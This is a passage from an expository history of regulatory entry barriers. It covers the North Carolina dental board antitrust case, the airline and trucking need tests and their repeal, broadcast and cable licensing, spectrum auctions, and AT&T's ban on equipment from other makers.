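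State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have asked a court to decide, but starting in 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons. The businesses closed or stopped offering whitening. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, accused the board of conspiring to exclude competitors.

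The board replied that it was a state agency. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court had held that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state acting as a sovereign. Private businesses can share that immunity if they carry out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the justices had to decide whether a licensing board also needed state supervision to be immune.

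The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that a licensing board controlled by active participants in the occupation it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises its conduct. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that such members may confuse their own interests with the state's even when they mean well. He wrote that an unused power to intervene does not count as supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, and not be an active participant in the same market.

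Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that a state agency is part of the state no matter who sits on it, and that practitioners had served on such boards since before Congress passed the first antitrust law in 1890. He also predicted that it would be hard to decide when practitioners control a board and which of them count as active in the market. The majority did not rule on whether teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe, and it did not require states to remove practitioners from their boards. North Carolina could let dentists keep regulating dentistry, as long as someone outside the trade reviewed their decisions to exclude competitors and could overturn them.

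## Proof of public need: airline routes and trucking permits

For about forty years, federal regulators made most new interstate airlines and trucking companies prove that the public needed them, not just that they were competent, as occupational licensing boards require. Under this test, known as public convenience and necessity, regulators could refuse a firm that was safe, solvent and cheaper than its rivals.

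American aviation is a useful case because Congress began regulating safety twelve years before it restricted entry. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, check that aircraft were airworthy and write traffic rules. Anyone who met the standards could carry passengers on any route. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 also required airlines to have a certificate of public convenience and necessity for each interstate route. Its safety rules were in a different title, which required certificates for pilots, aircraft and airline operations.

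### From airmail contracts to route certificates

Most early airlines depended on carrying mail for the Post Office, which had hired them by competitive bidding since the mid-1920s. The Watres Act of 1930 let the Postmaster General, Walter Folger Brown, extend and combine routes. It also let him pay for space on an aircraft instead of the weight of mail it carried, which encouraged airlines to buy larger planes that could also take passengers. Brown thought the industry had too many weak firms. In the spring of 1930 he met executives of the larger carriers to divide up the routes, and the companies that became United, American and TWA got the three coast-to-coast mail routes. The smaller Ludington line offered to carry mail between New York and Washington for 25 cents a mile, but Brown chose Eastern at 89 cents.

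After a Senate investigation, President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts in February 1934 and ordered the Army to fly the mail. About a dozen Army airmen died in crashes, and within months the government returned to private carriers. A new law restored competitive bidding, and some airlines bid far below cost to win a route, hoping for better terms later. Eastern, for example, offered to carry mail on one Texas route for nothing.

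The airlines called this destructive competition. They argued that it would ruin them, and that an airline losing money would be tempted to neglect maintenance. Safety was already a political issue, because a 1935 crash had killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938 the industry's spokesman told Congress that it had to pass the bill that session if it wanted to keep an air industry.

Michael Levine, a former attorney for the regulator who came to favor deregulation, thought the main purpose of the 1938 act was to protect existing airlines from new ones. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976), he reports that a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted it. In *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (1976), he adds that the airlines found a model in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which had already imposed a need test on trucking. The text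 of the 1938 act supports his reading. It called for competition only "to the extent necessary" for the sound development of air transportation, and it gave existing airlines certificates for the routes they already flew. These airlines had to apply within 120 days and show continuous service since May 14, 1938, but they did not have to prove that the public needed the service.

### How an airline applied for a route

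The Civil Aeronautics Board, which took over these economic powers in 1940, had five members. An airline that wanted a route sent the Board a written application, and the Board gave public notice. Any interested person, including the airlines that already flew the route, could then file a protest. The Board then held a public hearing, often combining several applications from the same region.

*State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* shows how long proving public need could take. State Airlines and Piedmont both wanted to run "feeder" services, which linked smaller cities to the main routes. Two examiners heard the evidence in Greensboro, North Carolina, from May 1945 through most of June. A year later they issued a 159-page report recommending certificates for both companies. In 1947 the Board certified Piedmont and refused State. State went to court, and in 1950 the Supreme Court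 upheld the Board's decision.

To grant a certificate, the Board had to find that the applicant was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, and that public convenience and necessity required it. The applicant had to prove the need (Ascik, 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). Existing airlines on a busy route could reply that they already met it, while an applicant for a quiet route had little traffic to cite as evidence. An airline that got a certificate still had to file its fares with the Board, which could suspend them.

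The Board could also block an application by not hearing it. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, proposed coast-to-coast flights for $79. The Board gave the application a low priority because other airlines already served the route, then dismissed it under a rule that canceled any application not heard within three years. World later tried again at $89, when the regular fare was about $174. Levine, who worked at the Board around the time of the first application, calculated that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with no more than three-quarters of its seats full. Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the Board, writes in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years around 1974 the Board declined as a matter of policy to hear any application for route changes.

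### No new trunk airline in forty years

In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy investigated the Board. It held ten days of hearings and called 72 witnesses, according to Kennedy's *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (1976). According to Ascik, 79 companies had applied since 1950 to become trunk airlines, which flew the main routes between large cities, and the Board had approved none. It had admitted no new trunk airline since 1938, and mergers had reduced the original sixteen to ten. Traffic on the trunk airlines' domestic routes grew about 280-fold between 1939 and 1974, based on figures in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

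The Board did let in other kinds of airline, but it kept most of them off the trunk routes. Local-service airlines connected smaller cities, and commuter airlines could fly without a certificate if their planes had no more than 30 seats. After the Second World War, veterans started airlines that the Board classed as "large irregular carriers" and barred from flying regular schedules. One of them, American Air Transport, flew 613 trips in 1950 at fares comparable to railroad coach fares, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952). The Board eventually forced most such carriers out of business.

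In the 1950s, the Board made an exception for flights between New York and San Juan, Puerto Rico, by giving Trans Caribbean Airways a permanent certificate. Levine reports that fares on the route immediately fell by half.

Some of the 79 rejected companies may have been poorly financed or badly run, so the number alone does not show how much passengers lost. Flights that the Board did not control are better evidence.

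### Fares inside California, Texas and Florida

The Board regulated interstate travel, so an airline that never left its home state could set fares without the Board's approval. Levine's *Yale Law Journal* article "Is Regulation Necessary?" (1965) drew attention to the results by contrasting California's low fares with those elsewhere. The gap remained a decade later. The table combines Levine's figures for January 1976 with figures Senator Kennedy gave in a debate with airline executives, published in *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977).

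| Year | Fare outside the Board's control | Fare under the Board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 | Same route: $44 |
| 1977 | Dallas–San Antonio: $15 to $25 | Same route: $41 |
| 1977 | Miami–Orlando: $18 | Same route: $36 |
| 1977 | San Diego–San Francisco, 456 miles: $32 | Boston–Washington, 399 miles: $56 |

William Jordan made a fuller comparison in *Airline Regulation in America* (1970), using California's record from 1949 to 1965. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan 1975) summarizes the evidence that the Board let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they could have charged without regulation. California's airlines could charge lower fares partly because they filled more seats. Over twelve years they sold an average of 71 percent of their seats, against 59 percent in the trunk airlines' coach service. The largest of them,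 Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), also produced about twice as much output per employee as the trunk airlines. Some of that difference came from the trunk airlines' first-class service and more complicated networks.

Theodore Keeler's "Airline Regulation and Market Performance" (1972) estimated what unregulated airlines would have charged on 30 busy routes. Keeler started with the trunk airlines' costs, adjusted them using PSA's experience, and added a normal return on capital. The GAO repeated the calculation with some changes to the statistics and extended it to 110 routes. It found that actual fares from 1969 to 1974 exceeded the estimates by an annual average of 22 to 52 percent, and that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The GAO presented these figures as rough magnitudes. It also noted that passengers would have had fuller planes and, on some routes,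 perhaps fewer flights.

The airlines answered that short flights between large cities were a poor guide to a national network. Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, said in the 1977 debate that intrastate airlines served no meals. But he put the cost of food at about $4, or 2 percent of a ticket, which was too little to explain fares twice as high. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny Airlines argued that profits from busy routes paid for service to small communities. Kennedy replied that the subcommittee's investigators had examined several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy of that kind.

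Jordan's evidence rebuts part of the objection about busy routes. On the same three California routes, the successful intrastate airlines filled more of their seats than the trunk airlines because they matched their schedules more closely to demand. The comparison is less informative about routes with few passengers, where a lightly regulated airline might have charged more than the Board allowed.

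### Where the extra money went

Despite these high fares, the trunk airlines earned an average of only 3 percent a year on their shareholders' capital in the first half of the 1970s, according to Kahn.

The Board could set fares, but the law forbade it to restrict an airline's schedules or equipment. Efficient airlines, unable to cut fares, therefore competed with more frequent flights and roomier seats. Less efficient airlines had to match them, which raised their costs, so they asked the Board for higher fares. Once the Board agreed, the efficient airlines could afford still more flights, and the cycle began again. Levine argues that the cycle stopped only when another fare increase would have driven away too many passengers.

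Kennedy's figures for the Boeing 727 show how much this mattered. PSA fitted 158 seats and filled about 60 percent of them, averaging 95 passengers per flight. American fitted 121 seats and filled 55 percent, averaging about 67. If a flight cost $4,000 to operate, PSA would need $42 from each passenger and American would need $60.

Passengers got comfortable, half-empty planes for the higher fares, and business travelers valued the frequent departures. But Levine inferred that many other people wanted cheaper tickets, because travelers joined bird-watching societies to qualify for charter flights to Europe. Airline employees also benefited, because a union could win higher pay without worrying that a cheaper competitor would take its members' jobs. Owners and managers gained security, since the Board usually arranged a merger for a failing airline. Profits alone are therefore a misleading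 measure of how much the rules protected the industry.

### How Congress ended the need test

In 1976 Levine predicted that Congress would not deregulate the airlines, because the industry had too much at stake. Congress deregulated them two years later. Most of the large airlines opposed the change. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, airline officials at first testified that it would bankrupt Eastern, Pan American and TWA within months. But United broke with them in 1976, and the Board came to support reform. Stigler's account of organized producers defeating scattered consumers fits the 1938 act much better than its repeal. *A Better Flight Plan*, from the airlines' own trade association, Airlines for America, now describes the effect of deregulation as "immensely positive".

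The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 first made entry easier. A new service only had to be consistent with public convenience and necessity, and opponents had to prove that it was not. The need test ended in 1981, control of domestic fares ended a year later, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. The act provided direct subsidies for small communities that might lose their flights.

The act kept the safety requirements. A new airline still needed an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had been responsible for safety rules since 1958. It also had to satisfy the government that it was fit, willing and able to operate. Congress listed preventing "any deterioration in established safety procedures" among the act's aims.

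### Fares, entry and concentration after 1978

Dozens of new airlines began flying after 1978, and intrastate airlines such as Southwest expanded across state lines. Inflation-adjusted fares had already been falling before deregulation because jets were cheaper to run than the planes they replaced, so simply comparing fares before and after 1978 would overstate the effect of deregulation. In *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated what fares would have been under continued regulation and concluded that actual fares were about 22 percent lower.

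Most of the new airlines did not last. By the early 1990s the industry had been through more than 150 bankruptcies and 50 mergers. Eastern and Pan American both stopped flying in 1991, and American bought what was left of TWA in 2001, so all three disappeared as warned, though not when predicted. Dempsey (2008), a critic of deregulation, describes the industry as very highly concentrated. By the mid-2010s four airlines carried about 80 percent of domestic passengers.

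The industry had been concentrated under the Board too. In 1977 ten airlines carried more than 90 percent of interstate traffic, according to The Hill. The number of airlines on a route matters more to someone buying a ticket than the national total, and ending the need test did not remove every barrier to entering a route. Severin Borenstein found in "Hubs and High Fares" (1989) that an airline that dominated an airport could charge more for flights to and from it. A new airline may also struggle to get gates or takeoff slots, and frequent-flyer programs give customers a reason to stay with a large airline.

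### Accidents after deregulation

Supporters of the need test had warned that competition would make flying more dangerous. Levine recalls an industry representative telling him at a symposium that without the Board, serum would never reach the hospitals. Yet the GAO reported in 1977 that the trade association and the Department of Transportation had agreed that safety was not an argument for or against economic regulation. It added that studies showed no correlation between airlines' profits and their fatality rates.

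In "Profitability and Product Quality" (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits tended to precede higher accident rates, especially at the smaller ones. The most natural explanation is that an airline short of money spends less on maintenance, training or experienced staff. Her finding gives some support to the argument the airlines made in 1938.

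This does not show that the need test made flying safer. The Board kept fares high, but the airlines spent much of the money on extra flights and still earned little in many years. The fatal accident rate of the large airlines continued to fall after deregulation in 1978, despite the bankruptcies. Better aircraft and air traffic control contributed to the decline, so deregulation may not have caused any of it. But flying did not become much more dangerous, as opponents of deregulation had predicted it would.

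The evidence on new airlines is less clear. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that jet airlines founded after deregulation had a worse fatality record than the established ones, though the result depended on very few crashes. Adib Kanafani and Keeler found the same year that newcomers were no less safe. Safety supervision failed in the case of ValuJet, a low-fare airline founded in 1993. One of its planes crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board. Some FAA staff had already recommended that ValuJet go through certification again, but the agency did not ground it until the month after the crash. A need test might have kept ValuJet out of the market, but it would also have kept out safe low-fare airlines.

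### Permits for trucks

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission control over who could haul freight for hire between states. The railroads had campaigned for the law, and the larger trucking companies came to support it too. Carriers already in business received permits for their existing routes if they could document past service. A newcomer had to prove public convenience and necessity, and existing carriers could object. The commission might refuse an applicant even where nobody offered the proposed service, if an existing carrier said it was willing to start. The act also let the commission regulate drivers' hours and equipment safety.

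Permits could be very narrow. One might specify which goods a company could carry and which highways it had to use, or allow it to carry freight in only one direction, so that its trucks returned empty. The law also let carriers set rates jointly, and Congress exempted those agreements from antitrust law in 1948.

Trucking had a case similar to the California flights. The 1935 act exempted unprocessed farm products, and in the 1950s the courts ruled that the exemption covered fresh and frozen poultry. Department of Agriculture studies found that rates for hauling poultry then fell by roughly a third.

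Trucking companies could sell their permits, so the value of protection appeared on their balance sheets. Buyers paid large sums for permits, whose only use was to let them haul freight where others could not. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made new permits much easier to get by putting the burden of proof on those who opposed an application. Later that year, American accounting authorities told trucking companies to write off the recorded value of their permits, which were worth almost nothing now that they were so easy to get.

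By 1990 more than 40,000 carriers held permits, over twice as many as in 1980. According to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982, though a recession accounts for part of that. Drivers had also benefited from the protection. Rose's "Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation" (1987) estimated that union drivers earned about 50 percent more than non-union drivers before the reform and about 30 percent more after it. Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* recounts that a lobbyist for the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, told *Fortune* in 1977 that Kennedy chose to start with the airlines because their defenders were much weaker than trucking's.

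The 1980 act kept the safety rules and raised the minimum insurance for most interstate carriers of ordinary freight to $750,000. Over the next decade, deaths in large-truck crashes fell relative to the distance trucks traveled. As with airlines, safer vehicles and roads may explain the improvement. Michael Belzer argued in *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000) that deregulation had pushed drivers to work longer hours for less money, which would make them more likely to crash. If so, enforcing limits on working hours matters more when competition is strong.

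PBS's interview collection *Deregulation* includes a recollection that reformers had expected trucking deregulation to save the public 10 to 20 times as much as airline deregulation. In "Economic Deregulation" (1993), Winston estimated that the gains were more similar, at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion a year for airline passengers and about $15 billion for trucking customers, in 1990 dollars. Airlines also gained about $5 billion a year because they no longer had to compete by flying half-empty planes, while trucking companies lost about $5 billion because the need test had been protecting their profits.

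## A limited number of licenses: radio, television and cable

Radio differed from airlines because a new station could make its neighbors impossible to hear, so an agency or a court had to decide who could use which frequency. In the United States, a federal commission took over that job in 1927. It and its successor later restricted FM radio, television and cable too, even though cable did not use the airwaves.

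### How stations interfere with each other

A receiver picks out a station by tuning to the frequency of its radio wave. If two stations use nearly the same frequency, the receiver picks up both, and their waves combine to produce a tone whose frequency is the difference between the two. If one station transmits at 1,000,000 cycles per second and another at 1,001,000, listeners hear a steady whistle of 1,000 cycles per second, which engineers call heterodyne interference. At night, AM signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so a station can spoil reception hundreds of miles beyond the area where anyone can follow its programs.

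According to the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928), there were 698 American stations in July 1927 and 90 channels they could use, 11 of them shared with Canada. Stations were allowed to drift up to 500 cycles from their assigned frequency, so two on the same channel could both obey the rule and still produce a whistle. Interference was worst in rural areas, which depended on distant stations.

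### The collapse of federal control in 1926

The Radio Act of 1912, which Congress wrote for radio telegraphy, required the Secretary of Commerce to license private operators. Regular broadcasting began in 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. A federal appeals court ruled in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923) that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse a license to a qualified applicant, although he could choose the station's frequency and hours. Hoover later stopped issuing licenses anyway, as established broadcasters had asked. After that, a newcomer usually had to buy an existing station.

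Zenith, a radio manufacturer, was licensed to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only when General Electric's Denver station was not using the frequency, according to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*. Zenith broke those terms, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled that the 1912 act gave Hoover no power to impose them. Hoover did not appeal, and in July the acting attorney general agreed with the court.

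Stations could now choose their own frequency, power and hours. Time's *Radio* reports more than 200 new stations in less than a year. Existing stations moved to better frequencies, often ones that other stations were already using.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the five-member Federal Radio Commission. A license let a station use a channel for a limited time but not own it. The commission could grant a license only if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", so an applicant that met the technical standards could still be refused, as was true for airlines a decade later.

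### Who gained and who lost

In 1928 Congress also required the commission to divide stations equally among five regions, which meant removing many from the crowded Midwest. Under General Order 32, the commission told 164 stations to prove that they served the public. It took no action against 81. Another 62 closed, more than half of them because they did not contest the case. Most of the rest had their transmitting power cut or went on probation.

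The commission then reorganized the whole band with General Order 40, issued in August 1928. It cleared 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations that could reach distant listeners without interference. Stations on the other 50 channels generally had to share them and use much less power. Commissioner Ira Robinson voted against the plan, partly because he thought it gave some stations too much power.

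Rural listeners gained clearer reception. The owners of established commercial stations also benefited, since the commission favored applicants with good equipment, money and a long record of service. *Broadcasting*, an industry magazine, reported in the early 1930s that the number of stations had fallen from about 735 to 608, of which only 420 could operate at the same time in the evening. *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), published in *Education by Radio*, a bulletin that campaigned for educational stations, counts 105 stations run by schools or government bodies in 1926 and 58 in 1931. Some would have closed anyway for lack of money, but many had received only part-time hours.

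NBC and CBS, the two largest networks, came to dominate the best channels. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced the radio commission in 1934, and its *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) found that 50 of the 52 commercial clear-channel stations belonged to NBC's and CBS's networks in 1938. Together, the two companies had over 85 percent of the country's nighttime broadcasting power. Their operating income that year equaled 69 percent of their total investment in broadcasting. Mutual, a rival network founded in 1934, had to rely mainly on weaker stations.

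The radio commission denied favoring the networks, and pointed out that many stations joined one only after receiving a good channel. That may well be true, because a network would seek out the strongest stations. But the shortage of clear channels still protected whichever network first signed up the stations that had them.

### Whether chaos made licensing necessary

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the standard account in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), where he compared radio regulation to traffic control. He reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government had to choose. Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, answered that almost everything people buy and sell is scarce. If one person grew wheat on a field where another parked cars, the result would also be chaos, which the law prevents by giving someone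 exclusive rights to the land. The government could define similar rights to frequencies, sell them to the highest bidders and let the owners trade them. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) explains that the aim would be to get the most value from the airwaves, even if that meant tolerating some interference.

*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990) found that Congress had seriously considered this option, though Coase thought it never had. Stations were already trading frequencies along with their equipment. In 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. Courts had also begun to recognize rights to frequencies. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the owner of Chicago's WGN sued a station that had moved too close to its frequency. In November 1926 an Illinois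 judge ruled that WGN had acquired a right by using the frequency first, and told the other station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. The next month Congress passed a resolution that required broadcasters to give up any claim to own a frequency.

Hazlett describes the 1927 act as a bargain in which large broadcasters got free channels and protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over the new medium. In 1925 an industry conference had asked for a halt to new licenses and voted down a proposal to extend the broadcast band, which would have increased the number of channels by about half. In 1927 the radio commission also refused to extend the band, saying that listeners would have to buy new receivers. Hazlett replies that anyone content with the old stations could have kept an old receiver. The commission later gave the better reason that other services already crowded the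 neighboring frequencies. Benjamin (2002) argues that when a government limits the use of the airwaves, it undercuts its own claim that scarcity justifies regulation.

In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, David Moss and Michael Fein (2003) offer a different explanation of the act. They accept that lawmakers understood the property-rights option, but argue that lawmakers rejected it because they feared that a few companies would control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson told Congress in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, its opponents could start new ones, but they could not start new radio stations if no frequencies were left. A market in frequencies would not solve that problem, just as a market in votes would not make elections fair. Moss and Fein also argue that existing broadcasters would not have wanted the act's ban on foreign ownership, because it reduced the number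 of potential buyers for their stations. But the ban also kept out foreign competitors, so its effect on incumbents is unclear.

Charlotte Twight, another historian of the act, objects that Congress had been moving toward legislation for months before *Oak Leaves*, so a single state court's ruling could not have been the decisive cause. Hazlett himself notes that many broadcasters would have preferred to own their frequencies outright once that seemed possible.

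The evidence shows what lawmakers knew more clearly than why they acted. Many may have sincerely feared monopoly and still passed a law that helped two networks dominate radio. Property rights would have favored incumbents too, because the *Oak Leaves* rule would have given the first users their frequencies for free. But an entrant could then have bought a frequency, or claimed an unused one, without persuading a commission that the public needed its programs.

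### FM radio and the television freeze

In the 1930s the engineer Edwin Armstrong developed FM radio, which had much less static than AM and let stations on the same frequency operate closer together. The FCC gave FM the frequencies from 42 to 50 megahertz in 1940. In 1945 it moved FM to a band starting at 88 megahertz, which made about 400,000 receivers and the stations' transmitters obsolete. The commission relied on a forecast that signals reflected from the upper atmosphere would cause serious interference in the old band. Armstrong and many other engineers disputed the forecast. RCA, which owned NBC, wanted more room for television at the lower frequencies. The FCC also adopted power limits for FM that CBS had proposed.

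Moving FM to a new band in 1945 had some technical merit. The new band had more than twice as many channels, and long-distance interference later troubled television stations at the lower frequencies. But the change burdened FM's pioneers and their listeners, not AM stations. The number of commercial FM stations fell from over 700 in 1950 to about 530 in 1957. The move explains only part of this decline, because television was also drawing away listeners and many FM stations belonged to AM owners who used them to repeat their AM programs.

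By 1948 engineers had found that television stations 150 miles apart on the same channel could disrupt each other. That September the FCC stopped processing applications for new stations while it worked out a better plan. The FCC expected the freeze to last several months, but it lasted until April 1952. Meanwhile, the number of television sets grew from about one million to more than 15 million, and the 108 stations authorized before the freeze had that audience to themselves.

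The plan that ended the freeze required stations on the same channel to be at least 170 to 220 miles apart, depending on the region. It provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities, using the 12 existing VHF channels and 70 new UHF channels at higher frequencies. The FCC wanted as many towns as possible to have their own station, so it spread the VHF channels thinly and few cities got more than three. UHF stations were a poor substitute because their signals did not carry as far and most existing sets could not receive them. DuMont, the fourth network, had proposed giving more large cities at least four VHF channels. It went out of business in the mid-1950s, and no lasting fourth commercial network appeared until Fox in 1986.

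The economist Harvey Levin estimated the rents from these licenses, and Hazlett reports the figures in 1985 dollars. In 1975 the 492 VHF stations earned rents of $847 million, or about $1.7 million each, while the 177 UHF stations earned $11 million, or about $63,000 each. VHF licenses were so valuable largely because the plan had made them hard to get.

Politicians could benefit too. *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (Ray, 1990) describes how Lyndon Johnson used political and network connections to build a broadcasting business worth more than $50 million. The Johnson family's station had the only VHF channel in Austin, Texas.

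### Limits on cable television

Cable television began in the late 1940s as a way to bring distant stations to towns with poor reception. A tall antenna picked up the signals, and wires carried them to subscribers, so a cable company could add channels without taking a frequency from anyone.

The FCC at first declined to regulate cable, but broadcasters complained that imported programs would take their audiences. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the 100 largest television markets from importing distant stations unless they showed at a hearing that this would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority over cable in 1968. New rules in 1972 allowed cable systems to import a limited number of distant stations, and other rules kept pay channels from showing many films and sports events.

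The FCC mainly wanted to protect local stations, especially the struggling UHF stations. It feared that cable would leave people who could not afford a subscription with worse free television. Broadcasters also had a fair complaint about copyright, because until Congress changed the law in 1976, cable systems paid nothing for the programs they retransmitted.

A federal appeals court struck down the restrictions on pay channels in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) because the commission had little evidence that they were necessary. The FCC then studied how cable affected local stations and concluded that imported signals took too little of their audience to justify the limits on distant stations, which it repealed in 1980. The share of homes with cable rose from about 20 percent that year to more than half by 1990. Satellites contributed greatly to that growth by making national cable channels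 cheap to distribute. Local television survived, and the number of independent stations more than doubled during the 1980s.

Broadcasters kept some protection. The FCC restored local stations' exclusive rights to syndicated programs in 1988, and since 1992 federal law has let local stations require cable systems to carry their signals.

### When a new station would hurt an old one

The Supreme Court considered in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940) whether a license protected a broadcaster from competition. A newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, wanted to open a radio station. The Sanders brothers, who ran one just across the Mississippi and planned to move it to Dubuque, said there was not enough advertising to support both. The Court held that financial harm to an existing station was not in itself a reason to refuse a license, because Congress had left broadcasters to compete. The Sanders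 brothers could still challenge the new license in court, since they might be the only people with enough at stake to point out the FCC's mistakes.

*Carroll Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1958) gave incumbents a better argument. The owner of a station in Carrollton, Georgia, objected to a new station in a nearby town. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a station's lost profits did not matter by themselves. But it reasoned that if two stations split revenue that could support only one, both might cut their news and local programs, and the public would be worse off. The FCC therefore had to hear evidence of such harm if an existing station offered it.

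This rule was milder than the need test for airlines, because the incumbent had to show that competition would harm the public. The FCC rarely, if ever, refused a license on that ground, and it abolished the doctrine in 1988. Still, an incumbent could object to delay a rival for months or years at little risk to itself.

### Low-power FM: testing a claim about interference

In January 2000 the FCC created a new class of noncommercial FM station so that churches, schools and community groups could broadcast. These stations could use at most 100 watts, enough to reach about three and a half miles. To fit more of them into cities, the FCC let them operate three channels away from a nearby existing station, which its usual spacing rules didn't allow. FM channels are 0.2 megahertz apart, so a station at 100.7 is three channels away from one at 100.1.

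The National Association of Broadcasters and National Public Radio objected. The broadcasters' association gave members of Congress a recording meant to demonstrate the interference, but the FCC's engineers called it misleading. National Public Radio was also concerned about reading services for blind listeners, which use a weaker part of the FM signal. In December 2000 Congress restored the spacing rule and ordered independent tests. The rule excluded many of the planned stations, particularly in cities.

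MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organization, ran the tests and published its report in 2003. It found some interference, but only close to the low-power transmitter. Depending on conditions, a separation of a few tens of meters to just over a kilometer was enough, whereas the rule Congress had restored required tens of kilometers. MITRE recommended dropping the rule, and the FCC asked Congress to do so in 2004. The broadcasters' association criticized MITRE's methods, and Congress did not act until December 2010. The Local Community Radio Act then removed the third-channel restriction but still required low-power stations to deal with any interference they caused. The number of low-power stations rose from roughly 800 to about 2,000 over the following decade.

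The broadcasters were right that interference could happen, but they greatly exaggerated its reach. It is less clear why they fought so hard, since low-power stations could not sell advertising. A 2012 FCC study found that these stations generally had no measurable economic effect on commercial ones. Some engineers may have sincerely expected worse interference, and some owners may have worried about losing listeners. Either way, newcomers waited seven years after the tests had resolved the main technical objection.

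### Auctions and license-free bands

For decades the FCC chose between rival applicants in "comparative hearings", which could take years. Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* how Congress turned to lotteries in 1981 and allowed auctions in 1993, though not for radio and television stations. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997, but existing broadcasters kept their frequencies without paying. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) estimate by a rule of thumb that auctions had saved the United States about $17 billion in economic losses, but that figure does not show whether auctions helped entrants.

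Mobile phones provide some evidence of what happens when a regulator issues more licenses. In the 1980s the FCC allowed two cellular companies in each area and reserved one of the licenses for the local telephone company. Starting in 1994, the FCC auctioned up to six more licenses in each area, and new national competitors emerged. The average price of a call fell from 47 cents a minute in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002. Much of that fall came from digital technology and from the new frequencies, which the government could have handed out in some other way.

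Auctions do not guarantee that new companies can enter the market, because an incumbent may bid extra to keep a frequency away from a rival. Verizon and AT&T accounted for more than 80 percent of the $19 billion bid in a 2008 auction. Reserving licenses for small companies was also risky. NextWave won many of these licenses in 1996 but could not pay for them and went bankrupt, and its frequencies sat largely unused for years.

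License-free bands spare regulators from choosing who gets a license. In 1985 the FCC allowed anyone to use new kinds of radio equipment in three bands already used by microwave ovens and industrial machines. The equipment had to stay below a power limit, cause no harmful interference to licensed users and tolerate whatever interference it received. Manufacturers had to get each model approved, much as they did for equipment attached to telephone lines, but neither they nor their customers needed a license to transmit.

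Wi-Fi and Bluetooth developed in these bands. Hundreds of manufacturers now make Wi-Fi equipment, and small companies have used the same frequencies to sell internet access in rural areas. The approach works best for weak signals that travel short distances, though devices in a crowded apartment building can still slow each other down. It would not have worked for the 50,000-watt AM stations of the 1930s, which could disrupt reception several states away.

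## Control over what may connect: the telephone network

Broadcasters needed a license from a government commission, but companies that wanted to sell telephones faced a rule written by their largest competitor. AT&T's Bell System served over 80 percent of American telephones in the mid-1950s, and it let customers attach only equipment it supplied. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all of it.

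AT&T put the ban in its tariffs, the schedules of prices and conditions that telephone companies file with regulators. The ban covered any device "not furnished by the telephone company", even one with no electrical connection to the line. AT&T could remove a forbidden device or cut off the customer's service. State regulators accepted this policy, as did the FCC after it took over interstate telephone regulation in 1934.

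AT&T argued that a telephone sends signals into a shared network, so a faulty one might shock a repair worker, put noise on a neighbor's line, or cause wrong numbers and billing errors. AT&T also said that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. Engineers could test the claims about shocks and noise, but the argument about control would have justified excluding every rival's product, however safe.

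### A cup on the mouthpiece

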